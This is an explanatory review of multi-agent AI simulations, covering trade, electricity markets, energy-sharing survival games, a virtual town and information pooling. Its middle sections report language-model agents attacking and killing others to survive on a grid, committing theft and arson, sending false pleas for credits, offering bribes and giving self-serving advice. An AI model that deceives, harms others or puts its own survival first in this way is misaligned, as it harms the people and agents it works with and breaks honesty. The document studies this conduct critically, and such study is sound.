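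The most elaborate form of dependence arose in another version of the world, which was divided by walls. Apples were plentiful on the left, bananas on the right, and a middle region had some of both. Agents could trade across the walls but could not walk through them. Different prices emerged on the two sides.

When the researchers cut the number of trees in the middle region to a quarter, five of the eight agents there became merchants. They bought the kind of fruit they grew where it was cheap and sold it where it was expensive, and they earned more than the other agents with the same role in that region.

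Without walls, no merchants appeared. Even when the middle had only a tenth of its usual trees, agents walked to where the fruit was. Walls made the regions depend on merchants, but this did not leave the merchants better off. With walls and equally few trees, merchants averaged 831 per episode, slightly less than the 843 averaged by the lowest-earning group in the open world.

### How goods change hands

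Agents that need each other's goods also need a way to exchange them, and small differences in the method had large effects. Johanson and colleagues tried replacing the posted offers with simple actions for dropping a piece of fruit or giving it to the nearest agent. The agents stopped using these actions after a little early experimentation. An agent that gives away an apple is certain to lose it, but it gets a banana in return only if the other agent has learned the same custom.

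The posted offers avoid this risk because the software carries out both halves of the swap in one step. This is mediation, in which a neutral party completes a trade for both sides so that neither can defect. Fruit Market is good evidence that dependent agents can discover trade, but it doesn't show whether dependence keeps them honest, because they had no chance to cheat.

Mediation would also be harder with data than with fruit, because the software could confirm that a file had arrived but could not easily check whether its contents were true.

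Trade also became less reliable when the software accepted only offers that matched exactly. An agent offering two bananas for one apple could no longer trade with an agent that asked for just one banana. This rule left almost no trade in four of the 14 settings, which differed in their numbers of trees.

Another change let agents press a button to accept the best offer nearby. Trades increased, but one group of farmers always ended up making the offers while the other accepted them, and in all 14 settings the price shifted in favour of the group making offers. With equal numbers of trees, Banana Farmers earned almost 1,500 per episode and Apple Farmers just over 1,000, whereas both had earned about 1,000 without the button.

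The two groups needed each other just as much as before. Johanson and colleagues suggest that accepting is easier to learn than offering, and that the agents that quickly learned to accept were therefore open to exploitation. A theory such as Nash's, which predicts the split from each side's outside option, would not account for this advantage.

### Learning to trade with strangers

Whether agents learned to trade in Fruit Market also depended on the learning algorithm. With an older algorithm, none learned to trade, and only eight of the 16 ever scored better than −970, the score for standing still and starving throughout the episode. That algorithm had worked in earlier research on social dilemmas, so when simulated agents fail to cooperate, the cause may be the learning algorithm rather than the incentives.

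Agents that train together can also pick up habits that work only among themselves. A farmer that always swaps three apples for three bananas would fail to trade with unfamiliar agents that offer one for one, even though the exchange rate is the same.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) presents a suite of tests for this problem, with more than 50 simulated worlds and more than 250 scenarios. Johanson's team planned to release Fruit Market as part of it. Developers can train their agents in a world for as long as they like, but the test puts those agents with others they have never met. In some scenarios a few strangers join a trained group, while in others a few trained agents join a group of strangers and have to work out its customs.

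The second edition of Melting Pot added roles, which let agents in the same world see different things and take different actions, as specialised producers need to. However, Agapiou and colleagues use "interdependence" for everything from pure competition to fully shared rewards, so a high score across the suite is weak evidence that agents cooperate because they need each other's goods.

### Cogs vs Clips

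A more recent game, Cogs vs Clips, makes dependence part of the rules. Agents called Cogs run a colony on an asteroid while automated opponents, the Clips, try to take it over. No Cog can do the necessary work alone, according to *the alignment league benchmark*, an introduction to the game by the AI company Softmax. The agents get a team score and can communicate only by moving and by displaying simple symbols such as a heart. Softmax wants to measure what it calls "organic alignment", in which agents learn to work together without a hierarchy.

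The energy rules go back to MettaGrid, the grid world the game is built on. Metta-AI's *MettaGrid Environment* documents an old version in which every action requires energy. An agent collects a resource from a generator, turns it into energy at a converter, and spends a fixed amount of energy at an altar to earn one unit of reward. It can also use energy to keep up a shield.

One agent can complete this whole chain by itself, so the rules create scarcity but not mutual dependence. An agent can also attack another, freeze it and steal its resources. The documentation lists the action for transferring resources as not yet implemented, so agents in that version had no direct way to trade.

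Cogs vs Clips gave agents more reasons to work together. According to the early edition of *CoGames*, Softmax's guide to the game's software, a team earns reward only by making "hearts" from carbon, oxygen, germanium, silicon and energy. The agents need to coordinate their use of chargers, extractors and assembly stations.

The later edition of Softmax's *CoGames* turns the game into a contest for territory and introduces four jobs: Miner, Aligner, Scrambler and Scout. Miners gather the resources that Aligners need to capture neutral junctions. Miners in turn need Aligners to capture junctions where they can deposit what they gather. Scramblers disrupt enemy junctions so that Aligners can advance. Capturing or disrupting a junction uses one heart.

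The roles are less fixed than those of the fruit farmers, because a Cog picks up its job at a gear station. A team that loses its only Miner may be able to equip another member as one, in which case its members depend on somebody doing the mining but not on any particular agent.

As with the software team of planner, executor and reviewer, the shared objective makes it hard to learn about motives from this game, because a Miner raises its own score directly by delivering resources.

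Softmax measures what each agent contributes by putting agents from different developers into teams and estimating how much better a team does with a given agent than with a replacement. This is close to the test of removing a partner, and it could identify agents whose loss would hurt their teammates' results. Finding out whether dependence itself improved cooperation would require comparing the game with a version in which every Cog could do every job. No such comparison with trained agents appears to be public.

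The software has since changed quickly. According to its package page, *cogames* is being retired in favour of a successor called Coworld. Softmax's *Division standings* lists Cogs vs Clips under Coworld, still running on MettaGrid. Scores from different editions may therefore come from quite different games.

### Balancing a local electricity grid

In a local electricity market, the energy is real electricity, at least in principle. Homes and businesses with solar panels, batteries or electric cars sell power when they have too much and buy it when they have too little. They can be useful to one another because their surpluses and shortages come at different times. They also share wires, so each can cause congestion for the others.

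Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera (2026), in *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation*, simulated such a market on a standard grid model with 34 connection points. Their agents learned to trade through reinforcement learning, without messaging one another. Each agent saw indicators for the whole system, such as congestion, overall welfare and reputation scores. An agent's trades changed these indicators, and other agents responded, much as ants follow trails left by other ants.

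Price alone could do part of this job, but if every battery charges when power is cheap, together they cause a new peak in demand. The additional indicators are meant to prevent that.

The study compared three ways of training agents, each with three learning algorithms. In the centralised baseline, training and decisions happen centrally. In the hybrid approach, agents act separately, but a central program trains them using everyone's private costs and battery levels. In the decentralised approach, agents learn and act on their own.

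The best decentralised combination reached a coordination score of 91.7% relative to the centralised baseline. Decentralised training also reduced the variance of the grid's balance between supply and demand by 31% compared with the hybrid approach, which makes the grid more predictable to run. The baseline still allocated power more efficiently. The choice of algorithm mattered, as it had in Fruit Market. One algorithm that did well under hybrid training was unstable when agents learned alone.

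These are good results for coordination without a central controller, but dependence explains only part of them. Salazar-Peña and colleagues included the system-wide indicators in the agents' rewards as well as their observations, so an agent gained directly from helping the grid. The decentralised agents also tended to import power, which suggests that they had a substantial outside option, because a household that can always buy from the main grid doesn't need its neighbours very much.

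The agents did form stable local trading groups without exchanging messages, apparently to avoid congestion penalties. Distance thus influenced who traded with whom, as it had among the fruit farmers. This ability to coordinate without messages might also help sellers keep prices high.

### Specialising without trading

Agents may settle into different jobs even if nobody makes them specialists. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, tested this with 18 language-model agents over 30 rounds. Twelve belonged to two families of six, and the other six had no relatives. In each round, agents formed communities, discussed who should do what, and then each divided its own labour among three goods. They needed all three, so more of one was no use without the others.

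All agents had balanced skills in one condition and complementary skills in the other, where each group was especially good at making one of the goods. A "lock-in" score measured how settled the division of labour had become. It rose faster with complementary skills and levelled off at 0.985, compared with 0.972 with balanced skills.

Complementary skills therefore sped up specialisation, but the final difference was only 0.013. Agents in the balanced condition, which could each have made everything, ended up with jobs almost as stable as those of agents with different strengths. An observer who saw only the final pattern could easily conclude that all the agents had to specialise, even though those in the balanced condition did not have to.

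These agents did not trade either. Each community pooled its output and divided it according to how much each member wanted each good. An agent that accounted for a sixth of its community's demand for a good received a sixth of the supply, even if it had made none. The agents needed one another's work, but none could refuse to supply a particular partner that had done too little. The arrangement was therefore closer to a common pool than to an exchange between an energy agent and a data agent.

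The researchers also built social psychology into the agents. Before acting, each agent assessed the emotions in others' behaviour, judged them morally and updated its sense of how close it was to them. These ties seem to have mattered when payoffs fell. Agents with close ties kept taking part in their community's division of labour, while loosely attached agents withdrew sharply. Ji and colleagues report that the contrast was especially marked when agents had complementary skills, because failing to coordinate then did the most harm.

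## What happens when agents can keep each other supplied with energy?

In three recent simulations of language-model agents, one agent can save another from shutdown by giving it energy, without any trade. The agents all need energy and have the same ways of getting it, so none of them makes a good that the others lack. The simulations are therefore better evidence of how agents treat each other when energy runs short than of what happens when each agent makes something the others need.

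### The Energy Society

In the Energy Society, Hansen and colleagues put five agents together for 30 rounds, each running on a different small language model. Three of the models have about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), one has 8 billion and one has 9 billion. Whenever an agent generates text, it pays:

energy cost = 0.015 × number of tokens × √(model size in billions)

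A reply of 1,000 tokens therefore costs a 4-billion model 30 units of energy and the 9-billion model 45.

Agents earn energy by doing jobs, which are multiple-choice exam questions. Each round has twelve jobs. A correct answer earns 200 units for an easy question, 500 for a medium one and 800 for a hard one. A wrong answer earns nothing, and the agent still uses energy for its tokens. If several agents solve the same job, they split the reward.

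Each round starts with a discussion in which every agent recommends an action for each member of the group, including itself. Each agent then chooses separately whether to attempt one job, donate energy to another agent, or do nothing and lose 10 units. Donations are the only way to restart an agent that has run out of energy.

The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its own energy in five runs and the group's total energy in another five. Both prompts also gave survival as the main motivation. They used the same five random seeds for both goals, so the groups faced the same selection of jobs.

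| Model (billions of parameters) | Rounds active, own-energy goal | Rounds active, total-energy goal | Actions spent donating, total-energy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (4) | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
| Nemotron (4) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% |
| Qwen (4) | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Qwen (8) | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% |
| Qwen (9) | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

Agents with the own-energy goal never donated energy. With the total-energy goal, four of the five donated, and Gemma spent nearly a third of its actions on donations.

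### Who received the help

Almost all donations went to the two largest models. Over the five runs, the 8-billion-parameter model received 28 and the 9-billion-parameter model received 31, while no other agent received more than 3.

These were the agents that kept shutting down. With the own-energy goal, the 9-billion model used 451 units of energy per round and Gemma used 127. The larger model used 1.5 times as much energy per token, so it must also have generated about 2.4 times as many tokens to account for the gap.

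Hansen and colleagues suggest that the small models revived the large ones to preserve the group's capacity to earn, but the revived agents used more energy than they earned. When the goal was to maximise the group's total energy, the 9-billion-parameter model earned only 0.36 units from jobs for every unit it spent. A donation of 100 units leaves the group's total unchanged at first, but the recipient then spends those 100 units to earn about 36. So on average, reviving this model reduced the group's total.

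The donors also shut down more often with the total-energy goal. Gemma shut down in two of the five runs and the smallest Qwen in one, while neither ever shut down with the own-energy goal. Adding up the table gives 109.2 active rounds per run with the own-energy goal and 112.2 with the total-energy goal, out of a possible 150, so the donations mostly shifted activity from efficient agents to inefficient ones.

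In the other condition, a self-interested agent had no reason to donate, however much weight it put on the future. The three small models never ran out of energy in those runs, so they never needed a partner, and the two large ones had little to give back. The complete lack of donations therefore doesn't show that self-interested agents won't support each other.

A better test of mutual support would have agents run short of energy at different times, so that an agent that gives energy now might need it later. The agents would then insure one another, and each one's survival would depend on what the others supplied.

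### What the variants add

The researchers also changed one feature of the world at a time, and some of these changes help to explain why agents donated.

Without the size penalty, no agent shut down and none donated, whichever goal it had. Agents seem to have used donations to restart others rather than to even out wealth. However, removing the penalty also made energy plentiful for the whole group, in addition to putting the models on an equal footing. Every agent now used 15 units per 1,000 tokens, half of what the small models had used before.

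A more informative test removed the agents' memory of earlier rounds, so they could not know who had helped them. With the total-energy goal, 16% of Gemma's actions and 10% of the smallest Qwen's were still donations. These donations cannot have been made in return for earlier help, so the theory of repeated exchange does not explain them.

Memory mainly helped agents judge risk. Without it, hard jobs made up 58% of attempts by agents with the total-energy goal, compared with 36% with memory. This made survival less predictable. Every model shut down in at least one run, but the group was active for slightly more rounds in total (115.6 per run, compared with 112.2).

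Without discussion, agents with the total-energy goal chose the same job as another agent 21.4 times per run, up from 8.6. They still survived longer because they no longer spent energy on discussion. The 9-billion-parameter model stayed active for 23.6 rounds instead of 10.4, and Gemma's donations fell to 13% of its actions because there were fewer agents to revive. At the energy rates set for tokens, discussion seems to have used more energy than the better coordination saved.

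Halving the number of jobs did not cause a general collapse. Agents with the own-energy goal still didn't donate, and the three small models among them still survived every round. With the total-energy goal, Gemma kept donating at nearly the same rate, 24%, and shut down in three of the five runs. But Nemotron and the smallest Qwen became more efficient. Hansen and colleagues tentatively attribute this to agents spending fewer tokens on choosing when they had fewer jobs to consider.

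Agents rarely harmed each other when they had the chance. In one variant, an agent could spend 10 units to sabotage a job, making it worthless to anyone who attempted it. Only the 8-billion-parameter model did this, four times in total, and only with the own-energy goal. But agents had little to gain from sabotage, since it also used up their action for the round and earned them nothing directly.

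Agents competed more subtly through their advice. Those with the own-energy goal more often recommended the same job to several others while planning to do something else themselves. If the others had followed this advice and succeeded, they would have had to split the reward. Some also asked for donations but almost never received any.

These results come from five runs per setting, and many figures varied a lot between runs. Gemma donated about ten times as often as Nemotron, even though the two models are about the same size and had the same instructions.

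Since any agent could attempt any job, the Energy Society mostly tests the effects of instructions and survival pressure. The prompts for the two main conditions differed mainly in one sentence about the goal, and changing that sentence was enough to move agents from never donating to sometimes donating until they shut down.

### Sharing and killing on a grid

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested what agents do when nobody gives them a goal. They used a world modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid.

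The agents live on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Moving uses 2 units of energy and staying put uses 1. An agent gains 50 units by stepping onto an energy source, and dies if its energy falls below zero. It can give energy to a nearby agent, or kill that agent and take its energy. It can also use 150 units to create a new agent. The prompt contains these rules but no instruction to survive or to do anything else.

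When energy was abundant, agents shared it without being asked, though how much depended on the model. In runs of 1,000 steps with up to 60 agents, OpenAI's GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash shared less when it attacked more. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini used its energy to reproduce and shared little.

The researchers then created extreme scarcity by placing two agents side by side, with 20 units of energy each, in a world with no energy sources. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy to the other agent in 83.3% of trials.

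Masumori and Ikegami report in their summary that attack rates were over 80% "in the strongest models", but only GPT-4o went above 50%, and the fairly strong GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did not attack at all. The samples also appear tiny, since every rate is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per model. GPT-4o's 83.3% would then mean it attacked in five of six trials.

This situation is close to the opposite of mutual dependence. An agent that stands still can last about 20 steps on its own energy, and it can gain up to 20 more by killing its neighbour. Sharing only moves energy from one agent to the other, so the two cannot both gain by cooperating. The attacks are therefore weak evidence about how agents would treat a partner whose work they needed.

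The wording of the prompt had a large effect. When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate dropped to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, though Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked in half the trials. Masumori and Ikegami think the change in GPT-4o may mean that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. The attacks may just as well have been a response to how the prompt described the situation, since adding one sentence removed most of them.

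Another of their experiments also makes a single survival instinct less plausible. A lone agent was told to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned that stepping on the poison would soon kill it. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the instructions every time, although it had killed to survive in half of the earlier trials. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most generous model, followed them only a third of the time. If the attacks came from a general drive to stay alive, the models that attacked should also have been the most reluctant to enter the poison.

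### Emergence World

Emergence World is a larger and much less controlled simulation by Emergence AI, a New York company that studies autonomous systems for businesses. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of a virtual town, each with ten agents, which ran for up to 15 days. The agents had more than 120 tools for actions such as moving, sending messages, publishing and voting. They could also punch each other, steal and set buildings on fire. Four of the towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four.

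Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. To recharge, the agent has to go home and spend "compute credits". Each agent starts with three credits. To earn more, agents regularly present their recent achievements and vote on who deserves a grant. They can also give credits to each other, or steal up to ten at a time.

Agents depend on each other more with the grants than they did in the Energy Society, because each needs the votes of others to keep earning. But any agent can supply votes, and they all compete for the same grants. Their job titles, such as scientist, explorer and resource strategist, don't limit what they can do, so no agent is a specialised producer here either.

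The towns had very different outcomes. The table combines the crime counts in Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own summary, with figures from Akkil and colleagues. Crimes are successful punches, thefts and arsons. False pleas are requests for credits from agents that claimed to have none but, according to the credit records, had some.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Credits given per agent per day | Confirmed false pleas |
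|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0.81 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 1.40 | 3 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 4.44 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | not reported | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | not reported | 0 |

The crime counts are not entirely consistent. A breakdown by agent of the mixed town's crimes in Akkil and colleagues' paper adds up to 237 instead of 352.

The number of survivors is a poor measure of how well agents supported one another. The Gemini agents all survived despite committing the most crimes, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed almost none and all died within seven days. Angelo (2026) wrote in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* that the GPT-5-mini agents "forgot to prioritize their own survival". Agents in the mixed town gave away the most credits, yet seven of the ten died.

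False pleas are a problem for any group whose members rescue each other. In Emergence World, a typical one claimed that the sender had no credits, was about to shut down and needed just one. The Claude agents, which committed no crimes, sent more of these pleas than any other group, though their flagged messages came from only about six episodes. Such a lie would have been pointless in the Energy Society, where agents could see one another's energy. Agents in Emergence World see only a rough bracket for each other's credits, so the need for energy can be easy to fake even though a delivery is easy to measure.

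Even a true plea for help may not be a reason to donate. One Grok agent held about 15 credits while telling others that its energy was at zero and it was dying. It never used the credits to recharge, so another one would hardly have helped.

Agents were also much better at proposing exchanges than at completing them. In the Grok town alone, agents made about 25 offers to buy a vote on a proposal. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two such deals, and in one of them the recipient returned the credits. No bribe to harm a third agent went through. One likely obstacle is that the agents had no neutral system that could swap a vote for a credit in one step, so one side had to act first and trust the other. The fruit farmers faced the same risk, since their gifts might bring nothing in return.

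### How agents affected their neighbours

The same model could behave differently depending on which other models shared its town. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in the Grok town, but only 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude agents had a slightly higher crime rate in the mixed town than in the Claude town. One of them, Kade, committed no violations in the Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent burned down Kade's home twice, and Kade then threatened it and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in more than 4,000 actions.

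In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Akkil says that both friendly acts and crimes spread from agent to agent. For example, an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour. If this is right, mutual support may depend heavily on how the first few agents behave. But Kade's thefts look more like retaliation against one agent than a habit picked up from the group.

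Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the makers attribute the crimes to the ample time the models had to develop distinct traits and behaviours. This explanation does not fit the Grok town very well, because its agents were punching each other within hours and five of them had broken the rules by the end of the first day.

The prompts are a more obvious possible cause of the conflict. Each agent had to maintain an "influence" score, and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to raise it, though it also stated that violence was a crime. The "conflict mediator" had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict" through methods that included physical confrontations, and the intelligence specialist's instructions included "Take what you can". The prompts could explain why there was so much conflict overall, but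 not why the Claude agents committed no crimes and the Gemini agents committed 683, because every town had the same prompts.

Emergence AI makes no causal claims about the models. It ran each town several times and reports that the broad outcomes were consistent, but the published figures come from one representative run of each. It also used the companies' cheaper models rather than their best ones.

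A second season began on 29 June 2026, according to JDN's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026). It kept the same roles, added models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, and introduced unexpected shocks. 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a news item based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes agents accepting false information from other agents without checking it and voting to "kill" one of the group. Accepting unchecked information is a risk for any group that keeps its members honest by cutting off cheats, because an accusation alone can get a member cut off.

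### What separates helping from fighting

The goal had the clearest influence on whether agents helped each other. In the Energy Society, the same models with the same energy costs donated when their goal was the group's total, but not when it was their own energy. Shutdown also affected helping, since agents gave mostly to those that had already shut down.

Scarcity alone did not produce fighting. Halving the supply of jobs in the Energy Society led to no collapse, while the grid agents attacked when there was no energy left to find. But the two worlds also differed in what an agent gained and lost by harming another. A saboteur in the Energy Society lost its chance to work that round and took nothing from its victim. An attacker on the grid took everything the victim had and could move in the same step, and the prompt mentions no energy used by attacking. So the difference in aggression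 may have as much to do with these gains and losses as with scarcity.

The value of a living partner should also matter, and the earlier model of repeated exchange makes it possible to estimate how much. In that model, honest trade is worth 2 per round to each agent, or 2/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the weight on the next round. Suppose one agent could instead destroy its only partner and take a stock of goods worth V. This would pay if:

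V > 2/(1 − δ)

The attack is worthwhile only if the stock is worth more than 20 when δ is 0.9, or more than 2.5 when δ is 0.2. Mutual dependence can protect a partner from attack, but severe scarcity weakens that protection by making it less likely that either agent will survive to trade again. In the grid experiment with two agents, the partner produced nothing, so the threshold was zero and any stock was worth taking.

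None of the three simulations tests this prediction, because no agent in them relies on goods that only a particular partner makes. Their results also have several possible explanations. Models behaved very differently under identical rules, and in the Energy Society each model appeared only once per group, so the effect of a model's size is hard to separate from the effects of its other tendencies.

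Prompts can also push agents towards one answer. *Survival Games* (2025), a study of contests between people and language models under severe scarcity, includes a prompt that casts the model as a robot "trapped in a game of survival" and tells it to follow logic rather than morals. A model that behaved ruthlessly when given this prompt might just be following instructions.

To isolate the effect of dependence, researchers would have to keep the models, wording and energy supply the same and change only whether agents can meet their needs alone. They could adapt the Energy Society for this fairly easily. In one version, each agent would see complete exam questions, as it does now. In the other, some agents would see only the questions and others only the possible answers, so that no agent could earn energy without a partner.

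## What happens when each agent holds data that others need?

Data is awkward to trade even when nobody cheats. Agents that only want to pool what they know, not sell it, often fail to mention the facts that matter.

### Arrow's paradox

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that buyers do not know the value of a piece of information until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for free.

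Suppose the energy agent wants to know when the wind will drop tonight so that it can run its jobs while power is cheap. As in the earlier model, a real forecast is worth 3 to the energy agent, and the data agent gives up 1 to make it. Any price between 1 and 3 would benefit both. But if the data agent reveals that the wind will drop at midnight before it is paid, the energy agent can reschedule its jobs and pay nothing. If the data agent waits for payment, the energy agent may be paying for a made-up forecast.

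Arrow suggested that a buyer might go by the average value of that kind of information in the past. If half of all forecasts on sale are real, the average is 1.5, which still covers what an honest seller gives up. If only a quarter are real, the average is 0.75, and an honest seller loses at least 0.25 on each sale. Honest sellers then leave, only made-up forecasts remain, and nobody wants those. Honest trade survives only if:

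share of real forecasts × 3 ≥ 1

At least a third of the forecasts must therefore be real. Economists call this process adverse selection, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) attributes it to hiding information from buyers until they pay.

Even an honest sale can create a competitor, since any buyer can copy the data and resell it. Laws can restrict copying, but Arrow thought they could protect information only partly, because using information tends to reveal it. For example, if the energy agent suddenly moves all its jobs to before midnight, its rivals can guess the forecast.

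Arrow thought that when copying costs nothing, the most efficient use of existing data is to give it to everyone who can use it. But if data is shared freely, nobody has a financial reason to collect more.

### Samples, reputation and escrow

One remedy is for the data agent to give away a sample, such as last week's forecasts, which the energy agent can compare with the actual wind. Old forecasts have little other use, so the seller loses almost nothing by sharing them. Samples work less well for an archive, because each one gives away part of the product. A seller can also prepare its samples more carefully than the data it delivers later.

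Reputation covers later deliveries too, but it depends on how quickly buyers discover bad data. In the model of repeated exchange, the data agent gets 2 per round if it is honest and 3 if it cheats. Suppose a fake forecast takes n rounds to expose, and the data agent sends fakes the whole time. Honesty is at least as good as cheating if:

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δⁿ ≥ 1/3

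If the energy agent discovers the fake at once, n is 1 and the threshold is 1/3, as before. If discovery takes two rounds, the threshold rises to about 0.58, and if it takes five, to about 0.80. Slow discovery therefore weakens the incentive to be honest even when both agents need each other just as much.

Buyers also have to draw the right conclusion from what they discover. Shi (2026), in *The Structure of Deception*, had groups of five language-model agents play ten rounds of various games and rate their trust in one another after each round. In groups that mixed models from different companies, some agents consistently earned less than others. Yet the exploited agents reported growing trust in the models exploiting them. These games did not involve trading data, but a reputation system built on such ratings would reward sellers who exploit their buyers.

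With escrow, the two agents don't have to trust each other, because a neutral party holds the energy agent's payment until morning, checks the forecast against the measured wind, and then pays the data agent or returns the money. This is mediation, as in Fruit Market, but quality is hard to check even for forecasts. An honest forecast of a 70% chance of calm will look wrong three times in ten, so one bad night is weak evidence of cheating. For much other data, such as an old customer record, there may never be such a clear test.

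### Buyers that forget

Arrow's paradox would disappear if a buyer could inspect data and then forget it if it decided not to buy. *Conditional Recall* analyses this idea by imagining a pill that causes such forgetting. No such pill exists, but a program can delete part of an AI agent's memory.

Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated marketplace called the Information Bazaar. A buyer agent starts with a question and a budget, and posts a request on a bulletin board. Vendor agents search their documents and reply with priced offers that contain the full text. Software narrows the offers to three, and the buyer agent reads them, decides which to buy, and immediately forgets the rest. It can then use what it bought to form follow-up questions.

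The goods were passages from 725 research papers. In one test, the buyer chose among three passages, one of which was sure to answer the question. Buyers that could read the passages, and not just the titles, were more likely to buy only the right one. The increase was 18% for Meta's Llama 2, 17% for GPT-4 and 5% for GPT-3.5. Much of Llama 2's improvement came from no longer buying extra passages alongside the right one. In the full marketplace, buyers that could inspect passages got better answers for the same spending. Without inspection, answers stopped improving once a buyer had spent about $50 in the simulation's currency.

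The buyers, all models from 2023 or earlier, also made some odd choices. GPT-3.5 sometimes bought two rewordings of the same passage, though it did this less when prompted to simulate a debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who wanted to save money. Llama 2 tended to avoid the cheapest passages, perhaps because it treated a low price as a sign of low quality.

Inspection solves only part of the energy agent's problem. The passages came from real papers, so the buyers had to judge only whether a text was relevant, not whether the seller had made it up. An invented wind forecast would look just as relevant as a real one. The scheme also requires the marketplace to control the buyer's memory. If the energy agent runs on its own machines, the data agent can't verify that the forecast has been deleted.

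*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) extends the scheme by letting the inspecting model buy information before it decides. For example, the energy agent's inspector could buy a record of how a seller's past forecasts compared with the actual wind. It could then start another inspector to judge that record, and so on. This might help expose invented forecasts if someone honest has kept a record. But each added inspector uses more processing, which the energy agent could otherwise sell.

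### Pooling what a group knows

These remedies all assume that the buyer knows what it is missing. An agent that knows it needs another agent's data has a reason to ask for it, but that need gives the other agent no reason to answer truthfully and gives neither agent the skill to combine what they know. The lack of skill is easiest to see when all the agents want the same outcome and share information for free.

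*Autonomous Agents for Collaborative Task under Information Asymmetry* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of this problem. In most earlier systems, all agents could see the same information. Liu and colleagues gave each agent access only to the information of the person it worked for, and set tasks that required more than one person's information. In the hardest task, agents had to find the longest period when six people were all free. GPT-4 scored 22.8% on this task and 57% on an easier one, counting the clashes between two people's schedules.

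The iAgents system helps agents keep track of the facts they lack. Each agent writes a plan with blanks for those facts, asks questions to fill them, and compares its completed plan with its partner's. With GPT-3.5, removing these plans cut the score on the easier schedule task from 37% to 10%. However, the agents marked about 4% of the blanks as solved after filling them in with "unknown".

The models are long out of date, but newer ones still have trouble with a harder task, in which agents don't know that they are missing information. Psychologists call this task a hidden profile. The facts that every member of the group knows favour a wrong answer, while the facts that reveal the right one are split among the members. *Consilience* (2026) reviews research on human groups since 1985, which has found that people mostly discuss what they all already know.

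*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, East Town has shelter and volunteers, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, so North Hill looks like the worst choice.

But one agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts rule out the bridge. The remaining two agents know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town and that a massive fire is blocking the truck, which makes the tunnel a poor choice too. That leaves North Hill, which still has a driveway. No agent can work this out alone, and nobody has told them that their information differs.

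Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports a large test of this kind. Groups of four agents, all running on the same model, discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring someone or buying property, then voted for one. The researchers ran 400 episodes per model and counted how often the better option won a majority.

Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts scored close to 100%. These groups could do worse than the 50% expected from chance because the facts they shared pointed to the wrong option. Claude agents in a separate pricing experiment quickly agreed on minimum prices, so the groups' trouble was not a general inability to coordinate.

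Li and colleagues found a similar gap across 15 models from other companies. On their 65 tasks, groups averaged 30.1%, while single agents given all the facts averaged 80.7%. The best groups, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67%.

They then looked for where the groups went wrong. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 3.7% of the time in normal discussion, and 92.6% of the time when the software made every agent reveal all its facts in its opening message. So the agents could combine the facts well enough once they had them, but failed to share them on their own. In the weaker groups, agents agreed on a popular choice before the decisive facts came out.

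These agents had what Falcone and Sapienza call objective dependence without subjective dependence, meaning they needed one another's facts but did not know it. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups with ordinary cooperative instructions were right 20% to 24% of the time. Warning them that others might hold different information raised this only to 37%, and instructing them to share everything raised it to 47%. A single agent with all the facts reached 73%.

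A short procedure worked much better, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy on the same 18 tasks from 3.7% to 80% without anyone telling the agents that their information differed. For two rounds, each agent had to share one or two facts relevant to the decision and give a reason why the current favourite might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting.

Larger groups gained less from discussion, which improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than 1 point in groups of seven. However, the tasks also differed between group sizes. Adding specialists may therefore make agents more dependent on one another but less able to use what the others know.

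### Withholding data that is free to share

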